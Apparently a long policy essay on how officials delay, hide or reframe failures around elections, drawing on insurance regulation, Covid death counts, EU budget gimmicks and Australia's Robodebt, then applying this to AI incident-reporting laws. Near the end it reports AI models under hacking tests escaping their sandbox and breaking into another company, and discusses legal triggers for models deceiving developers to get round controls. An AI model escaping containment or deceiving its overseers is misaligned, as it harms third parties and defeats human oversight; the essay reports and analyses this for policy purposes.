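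Delegation looks less dependable in real disputes, where whoever is blamed can respond. In 2002, the English education secretary dismissed the head of the exam regulator, who then made damaging allegations about ministers' involvement. The secretary resigned 26 days later. In 2020, the regulator's head left and the education secretary stayed in office. An AI company would have more ways to defend itself than most regulators. If a minister blamed it for a failure, it could publish test results or emails showing that the minister knew about the fault.

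### When governments appoint inquiries

An inquiry lets a minister admit a problem while leaving open who caused it. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, ministers may set up an inquiry into events that have caused public concern, but they do not have to.

*Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) examined how British governments decide whether to hold an inquiry. It compared issues that led to an inquiry with a random sample of the 620 that did not. About one issue in 15 led to an inquiry. Short-term blame avoidance, the amount of media coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. The model also included election periods, but the summary of its results does not list them among the strong influences. The study is therefore better evidence that ministers consider blame than that they follow the electoral calendar.

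*Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) examined 40 British events between 1984 and 2003 and found that media attention faded no faster when the government appointed an inquiry than when it didn't. Critics often say that ministers appoint inquiries to make people forget an issue, or to kick it into the "long grass". In the cases involving exams, coverage increased again when the inquiries reported.

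An inquiry can still help a government by delaying an official finding, even if newspapers keep covering the subject. If an AI failure in March led to an inquiry due to report in December, people would vote in November without an official finding on who caused the failure. To tell whether the minister chose the deadline for that reason, a researcher could compare the time allowed for this inquiry with the time allowed for similar ones in years without an election.

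British ministers must now consult a minister in the Cabinet Office when they consider setting up an inquiry, according to the Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025). This could make decisions about inquiries more consistent, but it also brings them closer to the centre of government, where electoral worries may be stronger.

### Whether blame improves policy

*Blame games and democratic responsiveness* (Hinterleitner, 2022) treats public disputes over blame as one way for citizens to influence policy. Politicians turn public anger about a policy into attacks and defences, which puts pressure on the government to respond. Fear of blame can also influence policy before a dispute begins. In the earlier worked example, the minister switched off a flawed AI system a year before the election only because exposure would have lost votes.

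Fear of blame also gives officials a reason not to look for problems. Just as insurance commissioners requested fewer special examinations before elections, officials responsible for an AI system might avoid a test that could show they had approved it too early. Blame is therefore most likely to improve policy when outsiders can find out what officials knew and whether they chose not to check.

Even when a government responds, it may fix only what people blamed. In 2021, for example, governments avoided another row over exam grades without removing the inequality. After a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, a government might likewise ban that model but leave unchanged the testing system that missed the danger. The government would have learned from the attack only if its reforms dealt with the causes that investigators found.

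### Coding AI decisions for a blame motive

A coder classifies a decision by whether it changed the public account of a harm, the person or body responsible, or the rule that officials follow. The coder also records whether officials made the decision before or after the failure became public. A decision can belong to more than one family. Withholding data also needs a separate code for hiding, because it can keep people from learning that any harm occurred.

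| Family and example | Evidence for a blame motive | Evidence for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: a department publishes an accuracy figure after an AI system fails | It switched to a more flattering measure after the failure, against its own staff's advice | It used the same measure before the failure, and outsiders can reproduce the figure |
| Agency: a minister gives a regulator the power to suspend AI models | The minister still decides informally, or transfers only the decisions likely to cause a row | The regulator has the staff and powers it needs, and also takes over uncontroversial decisions |
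| Policy: a ministry stops using AI to assess asylum claims | Internal papers discuss criticism but not accuracy, and equally unreliable systems elsewhere stay in use | Tests showed serious errors, and the ministry applied the same standard to less visible systems |

Documents or testimony about officials' reasons are the strongest evidence of whether they acted to avoid blame, especially if they date from before the dispute. A pattern across comparable decisions is the next best. The fact that a decision protected a minister is weak evidence, because a sensible decision may do that too.

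Officials can also fear blame at any point in a term, so a blame motive alone does not show that an election mattered. If a ministry transferred an AI system to a regulator eight months before a vote, the coder would need to know whether the ministry made similar transfers just as often in other years. If it did, the coder could still record a blame motive, but not an electoral one.

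## Hiding: withheld, undercounted and strategically timed information

An official who keeps a failure secret may never have to deny it, blame a contractor or apologise. Hiding takes four main forms, and researchers detect each in a different way.

| Act | Example from AI policy | How researchers detect it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not measuring | A ministry cancels the yearly error check on its benefits system | Compare official figures with a measurement that officials did not control |
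| Measuring but not publishing | A regulator keeps back a test report that it would normally release | Look for gaps in a regular series, leaks, court documents and testimony |
| Changing what counts | An agency stops counting AI incidents that caused no financial loss | Recalculate with the old definition, or look for reports bunched just below a limit |
| Releasing news at a quiet moment | A department admits a failure on the eve of a World Cup final | Compare release dates with a record of other news |

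### Not measuring

Nobody can leak a result that does not exist. If an insurance commissioner chooses not to request an examination, for example, researchers need figures from another source.

For Covid-19, researchers used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above what earlier years would predict. Suppose a country normally has 100,000 deaths a year, has 130,000 in a pandemic year, and attributes 6,000 of them to the virus. That leaves 24,000 excess deaths unexplained. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while governments reported 5.4 million deaths from Covid-19.

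Much of that gap may have innocent causes. Many patients died without a test, some countries do not register every death, and some people with other illnesses died because hospitals were overcrowded. Differences between countries are more informative. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak (2021) compared official tolls with excess deaths in 103 countries and territories. Many governments counted accurately, but Russia, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan reported far too few deaths, and excess deaths in Tajikistan were about 100 times the official toll.

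Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper (2022) found that the gap between excess deaths and official Covid-19 deaths was larger in more autocratic countries. Democracies should have had the larger gaps if fear of losing an election were the main reason for undercounting. A more likely explanation is that autocrats also want to look competent and have less reason to fear that journalists will expose them. But some democracies also had large gaps. The WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India, about ten times the official Covid-19 toll, though the Indian government rejected the method.

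### Keeping results back

Governments often have economic reasons to report an outbreak late, because other countries may respond by restricting travel and trade. Ramanan Laxminarayan, Julian Reif and Anup Malani (2014) studied reports of meningitis to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Fewer countries reported cases after 1988, when stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims to Mecca made reporting an outbreak more costly. After 1996, when a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, more of the countries that had not been reporting cases began to do so. This pattern suggests that governments report more when reporting brings help, although both changes followed large epidemics, which may explain part of it.

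The SARS epidemic shows how such silence can end. People in southern China began falling ill in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. In April, a military doctor told journalists that army hospitals in Beijing had many more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April, the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the mayor and the national health minister. These officials did not face competitive elections, but they still had careers to protect.

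### The CDC during the 2020 campaign

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a weekly scientific bulletin, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. In the summer of 2020, political appointees at its parent department began asking to see and change the reports before publication. In an email on 8 August, Paul Alexander, an adviser to the department's chief spokesman, accused the CDC of using its reports to hurt President Trump. He asked the agency's director to stop publishing them until he could review them himself.

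The bulletin's editor, Charlotte Kent, later told congressional investigators that a report on infections at a Georgia summer camp came out later than planned, after the director had testified to Congress on 31 July. She also testified that she had been told to delete Alexander's email. In 2022, a House subcommittee counted 18 reports that appointees had tried to alter, rebut or delay, sometimes successfully.

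Measurement was also disputed. In June, Trump told a rally that more testing found more cases and that he had asked officials to slow testing down. On 24 August, the CDC's website began to say that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test, even if they had been close to an infected person. The official in charge of testing said the new advice was meant to direct tests to the people who needed them most. The CDC reversed the advice on 18 September.

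The emails and testimony are good evidence that appointees wanted to protect the president, but it is harder to say how much the election on 3 November mattered. Alexander was also angry about reports on infections in children, which complicated the administration's effort to reopen schools, and the administration might have fought over those reports in any year. Democrats controlled the subcommittee, and the CDC's director told the Senate that the bulletin's scientific integrity had not suffered. The known delays to reports were short, and the bulletin kept appearing throughout the campaign.

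### Changing what counts

Officials can publish a figure on time and still mislead people about what it includes. In 2020, New York State's public count of deaths among nursing-home residents left out those who died in hospital. In January 2021, the state's attorney general reported that the figure might be as much as 50 per cent too low. The health department then released fuller data, which raised the total from about 8,500 to more than 12,700.

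An aide to the Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, told legislators that Cuomo's administration had withheld the data because it feared the Trump administration would use them against it. The governor's office also said it had needed time to check the figures. Cuomo did not face re-election until 2022, so this case points to avoiding blame as the motive rather than an approaching election.

A new definition can also improve a count. Until August 2020, England's Covid-19 death toll included everyone who died after testing positive, even those who had recovered and died of another cause months later. The government then limited the count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which removed 5,377 deaths from the UK total. Statisticians had criticised the old definition, and the health agency explained the change and published a 60-day count alongside the new one. New York's health department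 published no alternative count until the attorney general's report.

When a rule sets a limit, researchers can look for manipulation by comparing how many reported numbers fall just below and just above it. From 2004, the Chinese government gave each province "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident and made promotion harder for officials whose provinces exceeded them. If the ceiling is 500 deaths and officials report honestly, roughly as many provinces should report between 491 and 500 deaths as between 501 and 510. If a dozen provinces fall just below the ceiling and only one just above it, some officials have probably adjusted their figures.

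Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a sharp break of this kind at the ceiling in every category of accidental death. They treat it as a sign of manipulation, but it is not proof, because a governor whose province was close to its limit in November could have prevented deaths by closing the most dangerous mines until January. Reported deaths also fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives of their own. Those incentives might have made people safer, or they might have given more officials a reason to undercount.

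The ceilings affected promotions, not votes, so the study shows only that officials may distort a number when their careers depend on it. A department that had to suspend any AI system with an error rate above 2 per cent would likewise have a reason to report a higher rate as 1.9 per cent.

### Budget gimmicks in election years

The best evidence that governments hide more before elections comes from European public accounts. Since the late 1990s, European Union rules have limited a government's annual deficit to 3 per cent of national income and its debt to 60 per cent. A government that gives €100 million to a loss-making railway should record the payment as a subsidy, which adds to the deficit. If it records a share purchase instead, the deficit stays the same, but any money it borrowed for the payment still adds to the debt.

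Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in *It Isn't Just about Greece*, used this mismatch to detect what they call fiscal gimmicks. They calculated the stock-flow adjustment, Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁ + Bₜ, where D is government debt, B is the budget balance (negative for a deficit) and t is the year. If debt rises by €4 billion but the government reports a deficit of only €2 billion, the adjustment is €2 billion. A gap can have honest causes, such as a real investment or a change in exchange rates, but these should not grow regularly as an election approaches.

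In 14 EU countries between 1990 and 2007, the gap grew as elections approached where the public and auditors could not easily see what the budget contained, but not in the most transparent countries. With budgets as opaque as Greece's, the gap grew by about 1 per cent of national income with each year closer to the election. When Greece was excluded from the calculation, the yearly increase was about 0.5 per cent at the level of transparency in Italy and Portugal, or €747 million for Portugal in 2002.

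Alt and colleagues then looked for the accounting entries responsible. Subsidies recorded as share purchases explained most of the pattern, and governments also seem not to have recorded some goods when they were delivered. At Portugal's level of transparency, the two methods together came to 0.6 per cent of national income, a fifth of the deficit the rules allowed. In 2002, an election year, the EU's statistical agency challenged Portugal over €7.4 billion of subsidies to seven public companies, including the Lisbon metro, and the government refused to provide information about them.

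The true effect may be larger, because the statistical agency had already corrected some of the figures. Detailed data on accounting entries were available for only six countries, not including Greece. Some elections, including Portugal's in 2002, came early, and economic trouble can both bring down a government and encourage creative accounting. Alt and colleagues reduce that problem by controlling for slumps, banking crises and the year.

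This result may help explain why studies of official budgets find such small electoral cycles. Some of the extra spending may never have reached the official deficit. The EU's rules also increased the use of gimmicks in the least transparent countries, which suggests that a limit works poorly if outsiders cannot check the figures.

### Releasing news when attention is elsewhere

On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, wrote in a memo that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Such memos are rare, so researchers usually have to infer the motive from when governments release information.

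Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, examined 1,647 executive orders that US presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. Executive orders are useful for studying timing because the president alone decides when to sign them. For each day, they measured how much of the television evening news went to the top three stories, excluding any about an executive order. On days when those stories ran five minutes longer, coverage of executive orders was about 75 per cent shorter.

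Presidents were more likely to sign an order on the day before a busy news day. When the next day's top stories got five more minutes of coverage, the chance of a signing rose from 10 per cent to about 12.3 per cent. The pattern appeared only when the other party controlled Congress and was therefore more likely to attack the order. This timing makes sense because coverage on the day of the signing often features the president's own statement, while the next day's coverage contains more criticism from Congress.

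The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because it matched only news that the White House could have predicted, such as sports events and campaign appearances. Presidents were no more likely than usual to sign orders on 286 days with major earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings, although the news was just as crowded.

The study does not show that presidents do this more before elections. Djourelova and Durante adjusted for the president's time in office because an approaching vote might affect the use of orders in other ways. The government publishes every order in full, so this is a mild form of hiding. A department that released an AI accident report just before a party convention would draw less attention to it, but opponents could still use the report a week later.

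### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme begun in 2015, used an automated process to find and recover welfare overpayments. Although it relied on simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, it is the closest precedent for a government hiding what it knew about an automated system, because a public inquiry later obtained the internal documents.

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. If people did not supply other evidence, Robodebt took the pay their employer had reported for a longer period, often a whole year, and spread it evenly across the fortnights in that period. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system would divide the A$13,000 by 26 and assume the student earned A$500 every fortnight, including those without work. It could then demand repayment of benefits the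 student had been fully entitled to.

Officials knew before the scheme began that this might be unlawful. According to the overview of the inquiry's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), lawyers in the social services department warned of it in late 2014. In February 2015, the responsible ministers, including Scott Morrison, were told in a memo that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed that officials should work on one. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new law was necessary and left out the averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

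From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week, although nobody had properly evaluated the pilot. By late January 2017, officials had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, began to examine the scheme. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging, but not the warning from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, they sent the warning and falsely explained that the scheme had changed since then.

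In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that robodebt's rules reflected the law. Ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the inquiry thought the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting legal advice from the government's solicitor.

Several later warnings also stayed hidden. A consulting firm prepared a critical report that the department paid for but never received. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials neither acted on the draft nor asked for a final version. When tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging, the department corrected those cases but kept using the method. Continuing was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions.

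Two court cases forced the Australian government to stop the Robodebt scheme in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Its 57 recommendations included a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and a rule that advice should not stay in draft for more than three months without a recorded reason.

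A second investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

Those four included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme. The Royal Commission had rejected part of Morrison's evidence as untrue. It had found that Campbell stopped work on a request for legal advice and told the consultants not to deliver a written report. AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair* reported that Morrison welcomed the new findings and said departmental advice to ministers had been wrong. Investigators therefore disagree about who was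 to blame, but both inquiries found that officials had misled the people who were supposed to check the scheme.

Election dates explain little of this. Officials kept the legal problem from Cabinet 16 months before Australia's July 2016 election and misled the Ombudsman about two years before the May 2019 election. The draft advice arrived nine months before the 2019 election, and the government abandoned averaging six months after it. That timing looks more suspicious, but officials had resisted the same criticism since early 2017, and court proceedings largely determined when they gave in.

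Elections still influenced both the Robodebt scheme and the inquiry into it. The governing coalition had promised in its 2013 campaign to control spending, and officials designed the scheme to deliver savings. Labor, then in opposition, made the inquiry an election commitment and won power in May 2022. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the new prime minister, Anthony Albanese, welcomed findings that also damaged his opponents. An election can therefore end concealment as well as encourage it, because a new government has less to lose by disclosing what happened under the previous one.

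### Secrets that researchers never see

Robodebt became a case study because the concealment failed. Researchers who study only failed concealment can misjudge whether ministers hide more before elections. Suppose ministers hide ten AI failures in an election year and ten in another year, but take more care before the election. If journalists later uncover two from the election year and five from the other, ministers will seem to have hidden fewer failures in the election year.

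Excess deaths, bunching and mismatched accounts partly avoid this problem because they can reveal hiding that nobody has exposed. But they depend on another figure that officials can't easily change, such as total deaths or government debt. AI policy has few such figures. Insurance claims, court cases and companies' own records might help, but an AI system that gives slightly worse advice to thousands of people may leave no trace in any of them.

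Governments may also lawfully keep some information secret, such as medical records and details of unfixed software flaws. In Australia, Cabinet papers and legal advice are normally confidential, so the public had no automatic right to see the 2014 warning. But confidentiality from the public did not justify leaving the problem out of a Cabinet paper or giving the Ombudsman a false explanation. When a government keeps AI test results secret, as the United States has with some model evaluations, a researcher can ask whether the people authorised to check the results received them in full.

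Only the budget study links hiding to election dates across many countries and years. The CDC emails connect it to a campaigning president, but they come from one election during an extraordinary emergency. The other evidence shows officials protecting their careers, reputations or policies, often when no election was near. Whether officials hide AI failures is therefore likely to depend more on the chance of exposure than on the date of the next election. Hiding is likely to rise most clearly before elections where outsiders cannot check the government's figures.

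## Rules that limit delay and concealment

If officials delay mainly where the law lets them choose when to act, a law that removes that choice should reduce delay. American insurance regulation offers a test. Some states elect their insurance commissioner and others appoint one, and a new rule in 1994 reduced every commissioner's discretion.

### Elected and appointed regulators

The 2013 working paper by Leverty and Grace, *Do Elections Delay Regulatory Action?*, found that in the year before the relevant election, the chance of an intervention fell by 84 per cent under elected commissioners and by 63 per cent under appointed ones. The published version found no difference between the two groups in other years. If elected commissioners were simply less skilled or more lenient, they would probably have intervened less in those years too.

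The raw counts support the result for elected commissioners better than the one for appointed commissioners. Elected commissioners intervened 16 times in the year before an election and 30 times in the year after. Appointed commissioners intervened 41 times in the year before and 36 times in the year after, so their delay appears only after the model adjusts for the insurers' health and other conditions.

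Appointed commissioners delayed mainly when the governor's race was close. Their interventions fell by 87 per cent before races with a margin of about five points or less, and by 34 per cent before other races, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Elected commissioners delayed before all elections. Leverty and Grace measured closeness by the final result, which commissioners could only guess at beforehand. Most officials who would handle a dangerous AI model are appointed, so their behaviour when the incumbent is safe may be a poor guide to what they would do before a close election.

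### Prompt corrective action

The 1994 rule is an example of prompt corrective action, which obliges a regulator to step in once a firm crosses a measured threshold. Regulators calculate how much capital an insurer needs for the risks it takes. The commissioner may take control of the insurer if its capital is between 70 and 100 per cent of that amount, and must do so if it is below 70 per cent.

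According to the working paper, interventions fell by 93 per cent before elections under the old law and by 49 per cent under the new one. The improvement came from appointed commissioners. The estimate still suggested some delay by them under the new law, but it was no longer statistically significant. Delay by elected commissioners did not change significantly. The published abstract also reports that such rules reduced delay by appointed regulators but not by elected ones.

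This comparison is weaker than the one between states with and without an upcoming election. The rule took effect in every state at once, leaving no states for comparison, and the data cover only five years before it. Another change in the mid-1990s might explain part of the improvement.

### Why a threshold can work where a duty does not

A law that requires an official to act "when necessary" lets the official decide when that is. If the law sets a numerical threshold instead, a journalist can use the accounts to show that action is due. In Fox School's article, Grace similarly said that prescribed capital levels limit regulators' ability to delay.

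A threshold also protects the official who acts. Before 1994, insurers and regulators often fought in court over whether a company was insolvent. The new rule gave commissioners clear authority and let them tell angry employees and policyholders that the law required them to act.

Together, the two effects can change a decision that neither would change alone. In the earlier worked example, a minister three months from a vote expected to lose 2 points by switching off a flawed AI system and 0.70 points by waiting. Suppose a legal threshold halves the blame for switching it off, and openly ignoring the threshold loses another 0.50 points. Acting now then loses 1 point and waiting loses 1.20, so the minister acts.

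The threshold may have reduced delay simply because it was binding, so it did not have to predict failures very well. Earlier research cited in the working paper found that the capital ratio added little to the tools regulators already used to forecast failures.

The reason elected commissioners ignored the incentive is less clear. A governor can usually dismiss an appointed commissioner who breaks the rule, but an elected one normally stays until the next vote. Leverty and Grace conclude only that such rules work better when regulation is separate from politics. If that is right, a threshold for AI models would work better if an agency applied it rather than a minister standing for re-election.

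Officials and companies can also evade a threshold by manipulating the figure it applies to. European governments relabelled subsidies as share purchases to stay within deficit limits, and Chinese provinces reported suspiciously many death tolls just under their ceilings. The people bound by a threshold should therefore not control the measurement.

### Deadlines

A deadline changes the argument from whether an official should act to why the official is late, and may allow a court to order action. In 2012, a court deadline was one of the few things that could get a costly rule past the White House before the election.

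But deadlines can also lead agencies to rush decisions. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for deciding on new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that approvals bunched in the two months before those dates, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. Harder cases may also take longer, so the deadlines may not have caused the problems. Still, the result is a reason not to give AI testers a fixed date without enough staff to meet it.

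Legislators can also postpone a deadline that becomes inconvenient. In October 2008, after a train collision in California killed 25 people, Congress ordered railways to install automatic braking systems by the end of 2015. Two months before that deadline, when most railways were far from ready, Congress extended it to 2018 and gave some railways until 2020.

Agencies can delay even more easily by postponing the start of a time limit. For example, they sometimes discuss a draft rule informally with the White House before its 90-day limit begins. A law that gives a government 30 days to respond to an AI test would have the same weakness if the government decided when the test was complete.

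### Independent investigators

When an independent body investigates a failure, the people who might be to blame don't write the official account. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents, while a different agency regulates airlines. The NTSB's five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Under international aviation rules, investigations should aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Investigators should also publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. These deadlines would make it hard for a government to delay a report until after an election without anyone noticing.

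The evidence for this model is mostly its long record in aviation, but flying also became safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft. No study like the insurance one seems to have tested whether investigators' findings follow the electoral calendar.

Governments can weaken an investigator by withholding funding, even if they never interfere with its reports. In 1990 Congress created a board like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate chemical accidents, but it had no funding and did not begin work until 1998. Investigators also usually lack the power to impose their recommendations. The NTSB called for automatic train control for decades before Congress required it.

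The closest precedent for AI is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Joe Biden created by executive order in 2021 to study major computer intrusions. In 2024 it published a report that strongly criticised Microsoft's security. In January 2025, under President Donald Trump, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. These included the board, which was then studying Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An administration can end a board created only by executive order much more easily than one created by Congress.

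### Compulsory reporting and publication

Compulsory reporting makes it riskier for a minister to stay silent. In the worked example, a minister who could keep a flaw secret stayed silent for a whole term because exposure was so unlikely. If the company that found the flaw must also report it to someone outside the ministry, exposure becomes more likely.

Under a duty to report incidents, people report only what they recognise as reportable. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' internal incident reports with a separate review of patients' records. Staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients, often because they did not think they had to report that kind of event. A company's lawyers have more reason than hospital staff to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

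When information is published, more people can act on it. From the late 1990s, larger water utilities in the United States had to mail customers a yearly report on water quality. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) compared utilities in Massachusetts and estimated that the requirement reduced violations by 30 to 44 per cent among those that had to mail reports. Water quality is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and AI customers rarely receive safety reports directly.

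Utilities could also get round the standards by taking extra samples. At large utilities, no more than 5 per cent of each month's samples could test positive for certain bacteria. If 3 samples in 50 tested positive, the rate was 6 per cent, but 20 extra clean samples would bring it down to 4.3 per cent. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found evidence that some utilities did take extra samples for this purpose. An AI developer could likewise lower its failure rate by adding easy tests, unless the rules fixed the tests in advance.

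### What AI laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to make developers of frontier models report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table is based on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European Union's AI Act.

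| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
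| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish reports |
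| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |

A voluntary EU code of practice adds detail to the last row. Developers that sign it promise to submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The third row may matter less at first than it appears, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

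The deadlines in the two state laws also start at different points. California's runs from the day a developer discovers the incident, while New York's starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If engineers see convincing evidence on Monday but managers don't accept it until Friday, the company might argue that its 15 days under California's law began on Friday. By then, New York's 72 hours would already have passed.

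Both laws put far more pressure on companies than on officials. The state offices must review developers' reports, but the laws set no time limit and let officials decide whether to pass a report to other authorities. Both offices are under a governor. If their heads behave like appointed insurance commissioners, the main risk of delay or concealment will come after a report arrives, particularly before a close election.

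The yearly summaries don't remove that problem. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027 and the rest every 1 January after that. No governor can easily move the date, but it always falls about two months after a November election. Voters may therefore have to wait until the following January to learn about a February incident from the summary. New York's office could do better, because it can write rules requiring companies to publish information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

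New York's office also needs staff to read the reports. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that it made its first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a company a "large" developer. Embarrassment may deter such a company more than the fine. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed letting states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This might also reduce delay, because some of the officials receiving a report would work under governors who were not facing an election.

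Both laws require large developers to publish their safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the allegation is right, the group could make it because the documents should have been on a website. Nobody outside government can check for a missing incident report in this way.

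### Which duties covered the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's AI safety law did not require a report. State officials said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

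OpenAI lost control of its models, but SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law treats a cyberattack without human oversight as catastrophic only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers stolen weights only if somebody is hurt.

Only the remaining trigger, deception, is open to much argument. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is slightly narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether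 its models could hack. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, so the trigger may still not apply.

SB 53 may have required a less direct disclosure. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If OpenAI assessed that risk after the breach, its next summary should have covered the assessment, but would be confidential. New York's law has the same triggers and was not yet in force.

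The European duty is a closer fit. OpenAI signed the EU code of practice, which counts cyberattacks involving a model among the incidents to report. One of the models was not yet on the market, so the company might have been able to argue that the duty did not cover it. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that does not show which legal duties the company thought applied.

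The public learned about the breach because the two companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days after Hugging Face had stopped it. California requires companies to disclose some data breaches, but the duty falls on the company that loses the data. KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes of this kind, though other developers may have had them too.

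OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, it asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

### The federal bills

A draft federal bill from June 2026, before the breach, had a broader trigger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as loss of control, a failure of a model's safeguards, or unauthorised access to its weights. None of these requires an injury, so the Hugging Face breach would have met the definition. A failure of safeguards could also include every case in which a user tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, which might overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

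Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described further proposals. One House bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend.

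Like the insurance rule for companies with 70 to 100 per cent of the required capital, the Kill Switch Act would give officials a power but not necessarily oblige them to use it. The president can dismiss the department's head at will, so the insurance evidence suggests that the power alone would not prevent delay before a close election. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called for clearly defined authority to intervene, together with standard incident reports and independent assessments. The reports and assessments would at least make it easier to see when officials had a reason to act and did not.

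### The argument against automatic triggers

Many experts doubt that fixed thresholds suit AI, because the technology changes fast. The limit of 10²⁶ operations measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may fall below it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave society exposed.

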